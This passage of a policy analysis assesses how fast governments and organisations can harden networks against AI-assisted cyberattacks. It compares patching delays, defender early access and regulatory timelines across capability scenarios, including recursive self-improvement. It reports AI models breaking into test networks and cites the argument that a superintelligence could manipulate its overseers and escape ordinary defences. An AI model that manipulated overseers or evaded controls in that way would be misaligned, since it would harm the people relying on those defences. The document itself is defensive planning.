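AI tools save this company 11 days, but patching still takes far longer than a few hours. The largest remaining delay is the wait until a system can be taken offline. The company could shorten it by running two copies of each important system, so that staff can update one while customers use the other. That costs money and may be impossible for a factory machine or a hospital scanner.

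Finding flaws faster can also increase the backlog of fixes. If a team can install 100 fixes a month and receives 90, it keeps up. If AI tools double the number of fixes to 180, the backlog grows by 80 a month unless the team works faster or postpones fixes for less dangerous flaws. CISA's system for sorting flaws by risk should help teams decide which fixes to postpone.

AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI planned a trusted access programme and built Aardvark, a tool that looks for flaws in code and proposes patches. OpenAI later previewed GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Early access should help most at companies and projects that maintain widely used software, because one fix can protect millions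 of users.

Defenders' head start also has to leave customers time to install the fixes. If defenders get a model six months before attackers have an equivalent, and vendors spend four of those months finding and fixing flaws, customers have about 60 days to install the updates. In Verizon's data, organisations patch slowly and incompletely, so many customers would still be exposed when the six months end. Early access also does little for a council whose old firewall no longer gets updates.

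Replacing old equipment requires money, delivery of the new equipment and people to install it. AI can draft the tender, but US agencies must still wait for the budget cycle. Governments could reduce this delay by setting aside emergency funds and agreeing on contracts with suppliers in advance. For network equipment, this would probably save more time than writing patches faster.

### If capable attack tools are already in use

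This case is worth planning for. The Jakarta Post reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department have recently suffered AI-assisted attacks. The attackers may have used models less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks without human help. He expects open models of similar ability during 2027.

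Suppose a government wants a control in place by 30 June 2027. Counting back from that date gives the latest start for each lever:

- A platform operator that gives two months' notice, as Microsoft did, could announce its rule at the end of April, provided that it allows no postponements.
- A buyer that gives 174 days, as FedRAMP did, would have to publish by 7 January, with the technical rules already written.
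- If all insurers introduced a condition on 1 January, about half of customers with yearly policies would reach their renewal in time.
- The UK's ban on default passwords took two years and five months from proposal to duty. Legislators working at that speed would have had to propose their law in January 2025.

Organisations would also have to finish on time, which is doubtful for anything complicated, given how often work under these levers has overrun. Authorities should therefore use the powers they already have and start with work that needs little new equipment, such as requiring phishing-resistant MFA for administrators and closing unneeded connections to the internet. Haigh advises replacing or disconnecting internet-facing systems that can't be patched, scanned or monitored. Disconnecting is quicker where an organisation can do without the system.

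New lawsuits and statutes can't help by then, but existing laws still can, because a regulator that already has inspectors and a list of the organisations those laws cover can check the most exposed ones first.

### If attack capability rises over several years

A slower rise would give statutes and product rules time to take effect, but it would break from AISI's trend, which implies about 1,200-fold growth over four years. This case assumes that progress slows or that test results overstate what AI systems can do in real networks.

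In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues for the second possibility. He compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly supports this. Its agents completed an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

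Low reliability may matter less for attackers than for researchers, though. An attacker with a 35% chance per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.65⁵). Real attempts aren't fully independent, and each failure may alert a defender who is monitoring the network. Naam's evidence is therefore a better reason to expect slow automation of research than slow growth in attacks.

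Suppose AI reaches the dangerous level in December 2030. A rule that takes three years from proposal until its duties apply, like New York's, could be proposed in 2027 with some time to spare, but a law as slow as the EU's payment rules would come too late if proposed then. The main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin in December 2027, so if owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, only about 30% of devices would comply by December 2030. Each year of delay to such a law would lower that share by ten percentage points.

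Governments that expect AI to progress slowly should start with the measures that take longest. They could pass product rules now, increase the number of assessors and fund the replacement of old equipment over several budgets. Regulators could then update the required controls each year as attacks change. Waiting for stronger evidence makes sense only for measures that organisations can complete quickly.

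### If an AI system improves itself within weeks

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to develop better ones. If these systems take over most of the work, progress could speed up sharply, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI's contribution to research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

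If cyber task length also began doubling twice as fast, every 2.35 months, it would grow almost sixfold during a 180-day notice period, rather than 2.4-fold. However, METR measured general ability, and cyber skills may not follow the same trend. OpenAI reports that people remain central to its research. Neither company's results show a system improving itself within weeks, but a planner who considers that possible has to prepare in advance.

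No lever in the comparison could start and finish in that time. Even BOD 16-02, which had the quickest documented drafting and a short deadline, took about ten weeks from DHS's report to the due date. Only people who already control a system could act fast enough, for example by changing a default setting, cutting a connection or shutting down a service.

Before an emergency, a platform operator would have to test an emergency setting to make sure it doesn't lock out hospitals. An agency would need an accurate inventory, staff with authority to disconnect systems, and a way to keep essential services running on paper or on separate equipment. Offline backups and phishing-resistant MFA would also need to be in place. Directives and procurement rules can require all of this now, and auditors can test it by having an agency disconnect a system and restore it from a backup.

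### Whether hardening would make a difference

Supporters of societal adaptation think it is worthwhile because dangerous AI abilities will eventually spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who can build or use a capable model becomes harder as more developers learn to make one. It proposes ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare.

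AISI puts the gap between closed and open models at four to seven months, which is a rough measure of that buffer. The gap has been shrinking, and most of the levers take longer, so it is too short for most new programmes. Adaptation can still work if authorities begin before the first capable model appears, or if developers restrict access for longer.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that ordinary defences could not contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They say such a system could find weaknesses nobody had thought of and manipulate the people who run the defences, so patching known flaws would remove only some of its options. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence instead.

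The two sides disagree mainly about how far evidence from today's models applies to more capable ones. The case for adaptation would be stronger if organisations with good controls suffered fewer breaches than others facing the same AI attackers, and if these controls spread before the attackers' tools did. Its supporters should lose confidence if hardened networks were breached as often as neglected ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not be reassured by a successful defence against current models, because their argument concerns a much more capable system and society might not survive a failed first attempt. Their reasoning suggests that they would need strong grounds, before anyone builds such a system, for believing that its developers could predict and control its behaviour.

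The Zero Energy results support both sides. The network withstood GPT-5.6 Sol but fell to newer models, so the same defences can stop one generation of AI and fail against another. But the router mistake was an ordinary error that better hardening would have removed. AISI could repeat the test with the router fixed, the missing Windows protection turned on and a team responding to alerts, adding one change at a time. A large fall in the models' success rate would show which defences still work against current models, but not whether they would work against a superintelligence.

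Criminals with less capable tools already exploit missing MFA and old firewalls, so governments can require fixes for both without first resolving the dispute. But they need to resolve it before treating better security as a reason to let developers build much more capable systems.
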